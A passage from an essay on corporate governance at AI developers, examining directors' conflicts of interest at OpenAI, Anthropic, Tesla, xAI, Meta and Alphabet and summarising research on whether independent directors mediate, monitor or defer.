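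The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had been worth only $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion and their fifth $230 billion. The extra $80 billion would have come from SpaceX's shareholders, whose share of the combined company would have been too small. If xAI had been worth more than $250 billion, its own investors would have lost out instead. Both companies were private and had no market price to check the valuations against, so the other shareholders depended on directors willing to bargain with Musk, who ran both companies.

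At least one SpaceX director had interests on both sides of the deal. Antonio Gracias, whose friendship with Musk featured in the Tesla pay case, founded Valor Equity Partners, which had invested in xAI. That does not prove the price was wrong. Many investors owned both companies, and the price hardly mattered to anyone with equal stakes in each. But investors with more money in SpaceX than in xAI needed someone to argue for a lower price, and every director who could have argued for one owed the seat to Musk.

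Tesla is a useful comparison because Musk has never had a majority of its votes. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a struggling solar company that Musk chaired and his cousins ran, for more than $2 billion in shares. Musk owned about 22% of each company. Tesla's board did not set up an independent committee to negotiate, and Musk was involved in the process despite his obvious conflict of interest. The directors did make the purchase conditional on a vote of the other shareholders, who approved it.

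Some shareholders sued anyway. The other directors settled for $60 million, which their insurers paid, but Musk went to trial and won. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery criticised his involvement and found that the board had not fully dealt with its members' conflicts, but it held that the price was fair. The judge gave much of the credit to Robyn Denholm, whom he considered clearly independent. Two years later, in the pay case, another Delaware judge doubted her independence from Musk, partly because of her earnings from the board. The two rulings concerned different decisions, but together they show how holding a board seat can make a director less independent of the person who has power over it.

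Musk's work on xAI put Tesla's board in a difficult position, because Tesla also describes itself as an AI company. In 2024 shareholders sued in Delaware, alleging that he had diverted talent and resources to xAI and that the directors had let him. CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them.

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal to invest in xAI, on which the board made no recommendation. About 1.06 billion shares voted in favour and 916 million against, while 473 million abstained. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. In January 2026 Tesla still agreed to invest $2 billion, on what it described as the same terms as other investors in the round. Matching outsiders' terms is a reasonable protection against overpaying, but it does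 not address the question shareholders had voted on, which was whether Tesla should fund its chief executive's other AI company at all.

Shareholders now find such deals harder to challenge. Tesla, like SpaceX, is now incorporated in Texas, which lets listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3% in 2025, when that stake was worth more than $30 billion.

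### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with less than a seventh of its shares, so he can elect or remove any director alone. In 2019 about 68% of outside investors' votes supported replacing him as chair with an independent director, but his own votes defeated the proposal.

An earlier dispute shows how this affects directors who are supposed to bargain with a founder. In 2015, Zuckerberg promised to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime. To let him do so without losing control, the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue a new class of non-voting shares. The board set up a committee of three outside directors to negotiate with him. According to court filings, one of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during the negotiations to tell him how the talks were going and coach him on his arguments.

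The committee approved the plan, and shareholders passed it with Zuckerberg's votes. Investors then sued, and in September 2017 Facebook dropped the plan days before the trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. Outside shareholders got through a lawsuit what the directors appointed to protect them had failed to obtain. Anthropic's founders have since secured much the same arrangement Zuckerberg had sought, keeping control while giving away most of their wealth. They wrote the terms into the charter before selling shares to the public, so buyers knew the terms when they bought.

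Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each, so they can replace any director if they agree. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a director, the outcome would depend on the other shareholders, whose votes normally cannot change the result. A director who lost one founder's support could survive with the other's and enough outside votes, which gives Alphabet's directors slightly more protection than Meta's. This protection would not help a director who had angered both founders by delaying a product that investors also wanted released.

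## Conflicts that pass the formal tests

A director whom no founder can remove may still run a business that depends on the developer, own part of one of its suppliers, or hold a post at the agency that tests its models. Directors with such ties often pass every formal test of independence. The ties give them something to gain or lose from a decision, but are not evidence that they voted badly. In many cases the amount at stake is not public.

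### Running a firm that buys from the developer

Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI boards and runs Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots for businesses. He launched it in February 2024 with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, after raising $110 million from the venture firms Sequoia and Benchmark, according to Fortune (2024). Taylor told the magazine that Sierra was OpenAI's customer, not its competitor. He also promised to stay out of the discussion and the vote whenever the two companies' interests might overlap.

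Taylor's denial that the companies compete was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage their own AI agents, which brings OpenAI closer to Sierra's line of work. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Sierra is also one of the platform's "Frontier Partners."

The amount Sierra pays OpenAI is not public, but if it spent $10 million a year on OpenAI's models, a 20% price cut would save it $2 million. Taylor also has a reason to want thorough testing, even if it delays a release, because a faulty model could embarrass Sierra in front of its customers.

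Adam D'Angelo, another OpenAI director, runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Quora owns Poe, an app that gives subscribers access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Fortune (2023) discussed his position in an article on AI conflicts in Silicon Valley boardrooms. OpenAI supplies Poe with models and competes with it through ChatGPT. D'Angelo benefits from early and cheap access to new models, but he also benefits if ChatGPT improves slowly, so an outsider who knows about the tie still can't tell which way it would push his vote.

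The two bankers who joined in July 2026 have weaker ties of the same kind. David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY, and OpenAI has published promotional case studies about how both companies use its products. Neither contract's value is public. BNY takes in roughly $20 billion a year, so even a $50 million contract would be 0.25% of its revenue, and a delayed model would hardly affect the bank. Vince called AI "the ultimate capacity creator" in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, and his enthusiasm as a customer may influence him more than the contract's value.

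Anthropic director Vas Narasimhan is in a similar position because he is chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic said health care and the life sciences are among the areas where AI could do the most good. It is unclear how much Novartis pays Anthropic, if anything, but better models could help it develop drugs even if it is not a large customer.

### Financing and supplying the infrastructure

Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, heads Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by the asset manager BlackRock. The firm belongs to a partnership that planned to invest up to $100 billion, including borrowed money, in data centres and power supplies for AI. The partnership's members include Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI's competitor xAI. In October 2025 the partnership and its allies agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion.

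Ogunlesi's firm therefore gains when AI companies want more computing power, even if OpenAI never rents a building from it. If OpenAI slowed its training and other developers followed, data centres everywhere could lose value. The exchanges' fixed bars don't cover an interest this broad, because they apply to payments between two particular companies.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman showed that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all personally owned equity in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. About two months after its October 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras.

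The campaign describes this as part of a pattern of "self-dealing." The ownership is a real conflict, but the charge requires more evidence about whether the three men helped arrange the contract and whether OpenAI could have bought similar chips for less elsewhere. The campaign's account also doesn't give the size of D'Angelo's stake, which could be trivial or a large part of his wealth.

Altman has more of these interests than any other OpenAI director. *OpenAI Report Card* values his stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. Roughly $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. As chief executive, Altman is not an independent director under anyone's test, but his investments matter here because the outside directors have to decide whether such deals are good for OpenAI.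 In the case of Cerebras, one of those directors was invested alongside him. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings before any listing, though neither step establishes wrongdoing.

Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, also sits on the board of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a fusion company. Anthropic disclosed this when it announced his appointment. Google, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, has agreed to buy power from Commonwealth's first commercial plant. Liddell's tie is much weaker than Altman's, since no one has reported a deal between Commonwealth and Anthropic. The tie would become a direct conflict if Anthropic began looking to buy fusion power.

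### Shares in the developer and its rivals

Anthropic says its trustees cannot hold equity in the company, but this ban does not extend to its directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei each held about $20 billion of stock at the offering price. Yasmin Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that led a $450 million investment in Anthropic in 2023.

Listed technology companies also tend to pay outside directors partly in shares. A director who held 50,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price would have about $4.2 million at stake. If the shares fell 10% because a model was delayed, the director would lose $415,000, more than most boards pay a director in cash in a year. The director may well vote for the delay despite that loss.

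A stake in a rival gives a director the opposite incentive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board since 2008, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, whose models compete with Meta's. The firm could profit if Meta fell behind, and Andreessen hears about Meta's plans before the public does. There is no public evidence that he has used that information against Meta.

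Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to keep investing in AI start-ups. Fortune later contrasted his decision with Taylor's. Resigning removed the conflict at OpenAI, though Hoffman stayed on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

### Universities and government posts

A university can depend on a developer for research money even when the professor on the developer's board receives none of it. John Hennessy was president of Stanford from 2000 to 2016 and joined Google's board in 2004. Stanford had licensed Google the search patent that Google's founders developed as students there, and it sold the shares it received in return, for about $336 million. Raising money is a large part of a university president's job, so Hennessy had a reason to stay on good terms with Google even if he received none of the money himself.

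Zico Kolter was running the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement. A department head has reason to care about grants and free computing time for colleagues. It is unclear whether OpenAI provides either to Carnegie Mellon. If it does, Nasdaq's fixed rule on business payments would not disqualify Kolter, because a professor is not an executive officer of the university. A Delaware judge might give the relationship more weight, since ties to Stanford were decisive in the Oracle case.

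Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests whether people can trick AI models into breaking their safety rules. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 models describes tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan in late 2024. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the work that such tests inform. A founder of a testing company gains if developers test more, which favours caution, but could lose business by angering the managers who choose the testers. The value of any contract between the two companies is not public. Kolter's role as a founder reflects the technical knowledge that makes him useful on the committee.

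When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The foundation disclosed in a footnote that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

US conflict-of-interest law generally makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. Christiano's recusal rightly extends beyond OpenAI's own models, because a harsh government report on a competitor's model could help OpenAI. As a result, the government has lost one of its most experienced people for one of the centre's main tasks.

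The footnote covers only his work for the government, not what he should do at OpenAI when the Safety and Security Committee discusses how much access to give the government's testers. He might favour generous access because he knows how useful it is, or because he works with the people asking for it.

The centre's own independence has also come into question. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An adviser there could come under political pressure unrelated to OpenAI's revenue.

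### Friendship, old jobs and the next seat

D'Angelo's relationship with Altman began before either joined OpenAI's board. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman led from 2014 to 2019, invested in D'Angelo's company, Quora, in 2014 and again in 2017. A stock exchange's independence test would not count this history, because the money went to Quora from Y Combinator rather than from OpenAI. Despite these ties, D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which suggests that old business ties are a poor basis for predicting any single vote.

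Friendship sometimes affects how hard a director bargains, as the Tesla pay case suggested it did for Antonio Gracias. For most directors, though, the public has only a list of past jobs to judge this by.

A past job at the developer itself is easier to check. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so Nasdaq's three-year bar on former employees would not apply to him. OpenAI began giving employees a financial interest in the company in 2019, and neither the Foundation's announcement nor Christiano's own statement mentions whether he still has one. That may only mean he had nothing to report. In his statement, he also warned about the industry, including OpenAI, which shows that former employees don't always defend their old employer.

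A director's past job can tie them to one of the developer's partners. Liddell was once chief financial officer of Microsoft, which now supplies Anthropic with computing power. He left Microsoft in 2009, long before Anthropic existed, so his old job is hard to call a conflict today unless he kept a large holding of Microsoft shares.

The hope of future board seats is the hardest motive to document, because a director never has to disclose it and may not be aware of it. Board service can help a director get further seats. When Anthropic announced Reed Hastings's appointment, for example, it cited his service on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Technology companies recruit from a small group of people who know one another, so a director with a reputation for blocking product launches might get fewer invitations. The motive is probably weaker for Hastings, a billionaire who hardly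 needs another seat, than for someone earlier in their career who gets a large part of their income from board fees.

### Five ties under three tests

The table applies the exchange, court and charity tests to five of these ties, treating OpenAI as if it were listed on Nasdaq. Entries that begin with "Finding" report what a board or judge decided. The other entries apply the rules to public facts, and no board, court or regulator has endorsed them.

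| Director and decision | Nasdaq: material ties | Delaware courts: impartial on this decision | IRS: independent director of a charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor votes on the price OpenAI charges Sierra | Probably passes if Sierra only buys from OpenAI | Probably fails | Depends on whether he owns more than 35% of Sierra |
| D'Angelo votes on the Cerebras contract | Probably passes unless he runs or controls Cerebras | Fails if the stake is large enough to matter to him | Probably passes if he owns 35% of Cerebras or less |
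| Vince votes on delaying a model that BNY would use | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Christiano votes on access for government testers | Probably passes | Unclear, since he has no known financial stake but works for the other side | Probably passes |
| Gracias votes on Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla | Finding: Tesla's board classed him as independent | Finding: the trial judge held that he was not independent of Musk | Does not apply |

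OpenAI presumably counted both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent on its 2024 tax return, but the return is self-reported and predates the Cerebras contract.

Whether Taylor passes Nasdaq's independence test depends on which company pays the other. Sierra announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, and OpenAI took in about $13 billion that year. On those figures, Nasdaq's limit on Sierra's payments to OpenAI would be about $650 million, more than six times Sierra's revenue. If OpenAI paid Sierra instead, perhaps for work as a partner, the limit would be $5 million. The New York Stock Exchange's limit would be $2 million in either direction. A chatbot company could easily spend more than $2 million on its main supplier of models, so Taylor might be independent on Nasdaq but not on the New York Stock Exchange.

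The court test covers the most conflicts in this table because judges apply it to one decision at a time. This also makes it a weaker safeguard, since someone usually has to sue first. The first two rows involve contracts in which a director has a personal interest, so the answer is fairly clear. Vince's case is closer to the decisions that worry people about AI, and he would probably pass all three tests even if he were eager to have the model.

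### Recusal and OpenAI's conflict policy

A board usually handles a conflict through recusal. The director tells the others about the conflict, stops receiving papers on the subject, leaves the room for the discussion and does not vote. The minutes should record each step so that a court can check it. Under Delaware law a conflicted director can still count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance a meeting needs, so recusals need not stop the board from acting.

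OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, as part of changes that followed a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal. The policy's text would show which interests directors must report and who decides whether an interest requires recusal. OpenAI had for years promised in its tax filings to give the public the policy on request, but Wired reported in January 2024 that the company had stopped providing it. Charities must tell the IRS whether they have such a policy and whether directors disclose their interests every year. A charity can answer yes to both questions and still let each director decide what counts as a conflict.

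Taylor promised to step aside where OpenAI's business might overlap with Sierra's, but that overlap is hard to define. It obviously includes Sierra's own contract, and probably a partnership with one of Sierra's competitors. It less clearly includes the release date of a model that Sierra plans to use, or OpenAI's general strategy for selling to businesses. If he recused himself from all of these, he would miss much of a chair's work, but if he recused himself only from the contract, he would still vote on decisions worth far more to Sierra.

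Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, told Fortune in December 2023 that directors were unlikely to solve such conflicts by recusing themselves from particular briefings or votes, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy." Recusal suits a one-off deal, such as buying a building from a director's cousin, but not a director whose business depends on how fast and how cheaply AI improves, because an AI developer's board discusses that at nearly every meeting.

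Recusing conflicted outside directors could also leave too few people to decide and give the chief executive's vote more weight. If OpenAI Group's nine directors voted on raising prices for all business customers, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince would each have a conflict, because each runs a company that buys from OpenAI. If all four recused themselves, five directors would remain, including Altman, the chief executive. He would need the votes of two of the other four to win, instead of four of the other eight.

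Recusal also does not stop directors from using what they already know. Someone who learned in March that OpenAI planned to enter their company's market can skip the vote in April and still prepare for the competition. The chair also helps decide what the board discusses and when, and if a subject never reaches the agenda, there is no vote to recuse oneself from.

Selling a conflicting investment would solve more of the problem than recusal. D'Angelo could sell his Cerebras equity or put it in a trust that someone else manages, and then vote on chip contracts like any other director. That works for a small stake, but Taylor can hardly sell the company he runs. Directors like him can realistically either resign, as Hoffman did, or recuse themselves from a narrow set of decisions, which leaves most of the conflict in place.

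### Do directors without ties know enough?

The people best able to judge an AI developer have usually worked for one, invested in one or built a product on one. Boards that excluded everyone with such a history would lose Kolter, Christiano and most directors who have run a technology company.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, made this argument in an opinion piece for The Information after the OpenAI board dismissed Altman. He wrote that the wrong boards can damage companies, and that an impressive title at a policy research centre can create "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate. His firm was OpenAI's first venture investor and had a lot of money at risk that weekend. He also objected to the directors' values, blaming their belief in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. More business experience would not necessarily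 have changed how they weighed the benefits of AI against its dangers.

There is better evidence that outsiders struggle when a company is hard to understand. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), the economists Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied US companies that had to add outside directors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where learning about it was hard. An AI developer is surely one of the harder companies to learn about. But the study measured profits and share values, so it can't show whether outsiders make a company safer.

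The argument for expertise is also often too general, because running a company and judging whether a model is dangerous take different skills. Anthropic appointed Jay Kreps in 2024, when he ran the data company Confluent, and said his knowledge would help it build products for its growing number of business customers. That experience is useful to a company that needs revenue, but it does little to help a board decide whether a model could escape its operators' control. Taylor's stated reason for choosing Vélez and Vince was also commercial. Boards that say they must accept a director's ties to get the director's expertise should be able to say which decisions the expertise is for.

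Directors can often have expertise without a current financial stake. Christiano learned how OpenAI trains models by working there years ago, and Liddell learned how to run a large company's finances at Microsoft and General Motors. Neither needs a current stake in a customer or supplier to use that knowledge. The argument for accepting current ties is stronger for technical knowledge, because AI changes so quickly that someone who left the field in 2021 and stopped following it would now be badly out of date. Christiano kept up through research and government work, which replaced his old tie with a new one.

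A board can also hire independent experts to advise directors who have no ties. This works if the directors choose the experts, can pay them without managers' approval and know enough to ask good questions. But if the experts come from the same few firms, and those firms earn much of their income from AI developers, the experts will have conflicts much like those of directors who do have ties.

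## Do independent directors break ties or defer? Evidence from other companies

Too few companies develop advanced AI for anyone to measure how their independent directors usually behave. Researchers have studied thousands of other companies, mainly large listed companies and start-ups funded by venture capital. An independent director on a start-up's board often holds the deciding vote between founders and investors. Independent directors usually have a majority on a listed company's board, where their main task is to monitor the managers.

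### Who controls a start-up's board

The law doesn't require private companies to have independent directors, so founders and investors add them only when they see a use for them. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2020) traces the boards of 7,780 US start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Its main source is Form D, a notice that companies must file with the SEC within 15 days of first selling shares privately. The form names the directors and marks which are executives. Ewens and Malenko combined these filings with a commercial database of venture deals, then looked up the remaining directors by hand.

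They counted directors as independent if they were not founders or employees and had no affiliation with any investor. This test is stricter than Nasdaq's on investors but doesn't cover ties to customers or suppliers. Yasmin Razavi, the Spark Capital partner on Anthropic's board, would fail it, while the chief executive of a company that buys Anthropic's models could pass.

The average board had 4.5 seats, of which investors held about two, executives 1.7 and independent directors 0.8. About half of the boards had at least one independent director. Control shifted as the companies raised money:

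- After the first round of venture funding, founders and other executives controlled 48% of boards, and investors controlled 20%.
- After the second round, the most common arrangement was shared control, in which neither side has a majority. It covered 36% of boards, and the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director.
- By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

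In Ewens and Malenko's analysis, 32% of first-round boards had shared control, but only about 18% had an independent director who could break a tie. The 32% also includes boards that split evenly and have no independent director.

Independent directors also tend to hold the deciding vote only temporarily. When founders lost control of a board, control became shared 71% of the time and went straight to investors otherwise. When shared control ended, investors took over 85% of the time, and they rarely lost control afterward.

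How much control investors get depends partly on how badly the company needs their money. Amazon's cloud service, launched in 2006, let internet start-ups rent computers instead of buying them. In the industries that benefited most, founders became about 19% more likely to control the board at the first funding round, and investors about 25% less likely, relative to other industries. Leading AI developers need far more money than those start-ups did, which by itself should have given investors more control. Anthropic's investors still accepted little say over its board, presumably because so many others wanted to invest.

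The *Journal of Finance* published Ewens and Malenko's final version in 2026, but the data stop in 2017, before any company sold a large language model to the public. The sample also under-represents California, where several leading AI developers are based, because start-ups that raise money within one state can avoid filing Form D. Ewens and Malenko found an independent director on about 37% of first-round boards, but Venugopal and Yerramilli's count is lower. They found that only 34% of start-ups appointed a non-executive director at their first large venture round. Of those, 37% chose an investor, so about 21% of all the start-ups had a non-executive director who was not an investor. Ewens and Malenko think the database behind the lower count misses many directors.

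### Mediators first, advisers later

Ewens and Malenko concluded that independent directors at start-ups mediate between founders and investors. Both sides may be more willing to commit money and effort if neither can later impose its will on the other. A need for advice would not explain why start-ups give an outsider the deciding vote, because they could hire an adviser or let someone attend meetings without a vote.

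Their best evidence comes from venture firms with a record of replacing chief executives, defined as the top quarter of firms by the share of their companies whose chief executive had been replaced. When one of these firms joined the first round, the start-up was 7.5 percentage points more likely to have an independent director, against an average of 37%, and 3.4 points more likely to have one with the deciding vote, against an average of 18%. Tie-breaking directors were less common when an investor had already backed the same founder or chief executive at an earlier company. Both patterns make sense if the parties add a mediator when they expect conflict.

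Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, has described the job similarly. Ewens and Malenko quote him as saying that independent directors should "serve as a catalyst and bridge between management and investors."

Directors who joined at least five years after the first venture round were more likely to have been senior executives or to have served on a listed company's board, while those who joined early were more often former founders. About 35% of start-ups heading for a stock market listing added an independent director shortly beforehand, compared with about 15% of those heading for a sale. Some of those planning to list were probably preparing for the exchanges' rules on independent majorities. OpenAI's appointment of two bank chief executives in July 2026, ahead of a possible listing, looks like a similar move.

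By that stage investors usually control the board and can outvote an adviser, whose influence depends on persuading them. In a summary of the research, Malenko expects mediation to matter most when money is scarce and investors struggle to sell their stakes. In a boom, founders and investors have less to argue about.

All of this evidence about how directors behave is indirect, because Ewens and Malenko could see who sat on each board but not how anyone voted. A start-up's filings would look the same even if the mediator it appointed sided with the investors every time.

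### What one seat in five is worth

The typical second-round board has two founders, two investors and one independent director, so a proposal needs three votes to pass. If the founders vote together and the investors vote together, each pair needs the support of either the other pair or the independent director.

The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on how often each bloc's votes make a proposal pass when blocs join in support one at a time, across every possible order. On this board, the second bloc to join always completes the majority. Three blocs can join in six orders, and each comes second in two of them, so each has a third of the power. The independent director has 20% of the seats but 33% of the voting power, twice as much as any single founder or investor.

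The index treats every order as equally likely, but on a real board the director's power depends on how often founders and investors disagree.

| Founders | Investors | Votes in favour before the independent director votes | Does the independent director decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 4 | No |
| For | Against | 2 | Yes |
| Against | For | 2 | Yes |
| Against | Against | 0 | No |

If founders and investors disagree on one vote in ten, the independent director decides that one and can't change the other nine.

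This matters when a board decides whether to release a risky AI model. If the founders want to launch before a competitor does and the investors want the revenue, the proposal has four votes before the independent director speaks. To stop it, the director would have to win over two of them. The deciding vote protects founders and investors from each other, but it gives the director no formal power to resist commercial pressure that both groups feel.

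If an investor replaces one of the two founders on a five-member board, the investors have three votes and can win alone. The independent director still has one seat in five, but that vote no longer affects the outcome when the investors agree. On a nine-member board with five independent directors, the independents can win alone if they vote together. Most large listed companies have a majority of independent directors, and researchers studying them ask whether that majority uses its power.

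### Directors as arbitrators

Brian Broughman, a law professor, developed the theory behind the mediation argument. In an earlier sample of more than 200 financing rounds, investors controlled 25% of boards, founders controlled 14%, and neither side controlled the remaining 61%. Economic theories of the time assumed that one side had to be in control, so they could not explain the most common arrangement. *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman 2008) models the independent director as an arbitrator who must choose between the founder's proposal and the investor's.

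His main example puts the possible actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The founder likes 0 best and the investor likes 1 best. If the board chooses action *a*, the founder's payoff is 1 − *a*² and the investor's is 1 − (1 − *a*)². The scale could represent the date of a sale, which the founder wants to be late and the investor wants to be early.

If the founder controls the board, the founder chooses 0 and gets 1, while the investor gets nothing, for a total of 1. If the investor controls it, the investor gets 1 and the founder gets nothing. At the midpoint each gets 0.75, for the highest possible total, 1.5. A founder and an investor who could trust each other would choose the midpoint, but whichever controls the board has a reason to move away from it.

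Now suppose an independent director who prefers 0.5 has the deciding vote, and everyone knows it. If the investor proposes 0.8, the founder can win with 0.3, which is closer to the director's preference. The investor would do better to propose 0.6, but the founder could then win with 0.45. Each has a reason to keep moving toward 0.5 until both propose it. The board then agrees unanimously, so the director never has to break a tie.

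A director whose preference is unknown still moderates both sides, but less well than a predictable one. If the director's preference is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the founder proposes 0.25, the investor proposes 0.75, and each wins half the time. Each expects a payoff of about 0.69, compared with 0.75 when the director is predictable.

Founders and investors often choose an independent director much as other parties choose an arbitrator. Broughman found that their contracts typically require both groups to approve the person, either unanimously or through separate votes. In *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (2010), he argued that these directors' main role is to arbitrate disputes, not to monitor managers. Few AI developers choose directors this way. Musk and Zuckerberg can choose directors without anyone else's agreement, and before Anthropic's listing,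 its charter let the chief executive, rather than a neutral director, break ties.

The compromise that Broughman calls efficient is best only for the founder and the investor, because Broughman's model includes no payoff for the public. Suppose the founders of an AI developer want six weeks of safety testing before a launch, the investors want two, and the independent director settles on four. If the AI system needs twenty weeks of testing, the director has mediated successfully, but the public, which has no seat on the board, is still at risk.

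### Whom the tie-breaker favours

In Broughman's model, a director's bias towards the investor does more harm than bias towards the founder. If the director favours the founder's plan and another plan would create more value overall, the investor can pay the founder to accept the better plan. If the director favours the investor's plan, the founder usually has no money to pay the investor to give it up. That lack of money is a more realistic assumption for a young founder with an untested idea than for someone as wealthy as Musk or Zuckerberg.

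Investors can also do more for an independent director's career than founders can. A venture firm sits on many boards and can recommend a cooperative director for the next one, while most founders run one company. Ewens and Malenko found that 20% of independent directors at the first funding round already had a professional connection to someone on the board, rising to 30% by the fourth. Nearly all of these connections were to investors, and only about 1% of independent directors had one to the executives. When Ewens and Malenko counted each connected director as a vote for the side that director knew, 10% to 13% of boards with shared control became investor-controlled, and 1% to 3% became founder-controlled.

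They give several reasons to think that most of these directors are not beholden to investors. Directors have legal duties to the whole company, they usually receive the same type of shares as founders and employees, and the average independent director in the data held only 1.16 independent board seats over a career. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a director who never got a second seat may still have hoped for one when voting.

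Evidence from company sales suggests that control of the board affects who gains from a dispute. Broughman and Fried (2010), in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, examined 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. Venture investors usually have a contractual right to recover a set amount before founders and employees receive anything. In 11 of the 50 sales, investors gave up part of that amount, $3.7 million on average. Other things equal, they gave up about $1.5 million more when they lacked a board majority, because they needed at least one other director's vote to approve the sale.

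The average company in the study sold for $55 million, so $1.5 million is a modest but real sum. How much of that sum independent directors secured is unclear, because a founder on the board could have held out for the same concession. The money went to founders, employees and other ordinary shareholders, so the study provides no evidence that sharing control of a board helps anyone outside the company.

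### Dismissals and profits at listed companies

Large listed companies usually have thousands of shareholders, most of whom pay little attention to the managers, so the independent directors have more monitoring to do. The clearest test of this monitoring is whether they remove a chief executive who performs badly.

Weisbach (1988), in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover*, studied 367 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 1974 and 1983. He compared boards on which outside directors held at least 60% of the seats with boards that insiders dominated. Poor share returns and falling earnings were more likely to lead to the chief executive's resignation when outsiders dominated. The difference remained after he allowed for company size, ownership and industry, but boards of both kinds rarely removed a chief executive.

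This is some of the best evidence that outside directors don't simply defer. But these directors were acting for shareholders who were losing money, so commercial pressure and their duty both favoured removing the chief executive. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive of a fast-growing company. Weisbach's method would not detect a general willingness among directors to do that.

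Having more independent directors does not seem to make companies more profitable on average. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) examined 934 of the largest US companies over about a decade, using several measures of profit, growth and share returns. Companies with poor profits tended to add independent directors, but companies with more of them did not perform better afterwards.

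A study by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas offers one explanation. When new rules made companies add outside directors, they compared companies that had lacked a fully independent audit committee with companies that already had one. They judged how hard a company was to understand by how many financial analysts followed it, how much the analysts disagreed and how wrong their forecasts were. Adding outside directors helped companies that were easy to understand and hurt those that were hard to understand. These gains and losses largely cancel out across all companies, so a study that looked only at the average could easily find no effect.

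### Friends and cheerleaders

The average results may also be weak because many independent directors are independent only on paper. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, looked at the boards of America's hundred largest companies between 1996 and 2005. They recorded whether each director shared a university, military service, home region, academic subject, industry or acquaintance with the chief executive. They did not count a director with two or more of these links as socially independent.

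By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were also socially independent. The socially independent boards paid the chief executive less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Sharing a home region or a university subject is a far weaker tie than owning a plane together, as in the Zynga case. Since even these weak ties were associated with different decisions, the Delaware legislature seems too quick to presume that a director who passes an exchange's test is impartial.

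Managers can also choose strangers who already admire the company. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) measured directors' opinions before their appointment by studying stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Before they joined, 82% of their recommendations on those companies were to buy the shares, compared with about 57% of other analysts' recommendations. The appointed analysts had also shown little skill in judging those companies.

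Such directors usually pass an exchange's independence test, because neither Nasdaq nor the New York Stock Exchange disqualifies anyone for having praised the company. Companies that appointed friendly analysts were also more likely to have managers on the nominating committee, as Anthropic does. Analysts are a small fraction of independent directors, and others may differ. Still, outsiders can check an AI developer the same way, by reading what a new director said about AI risk or the company before joining.

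### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler measure that needs no information about friendships or opinions. They called a director co-opted if the director joined the board after the current chief executive took office, and they measured co-option as the share of board seats held by co-opted directors. If six of a board's ten directors are co-opted, co-option is 0.6. The idea is that chief executives influence who joins, even when a committee of independent directors formally makes the choice.

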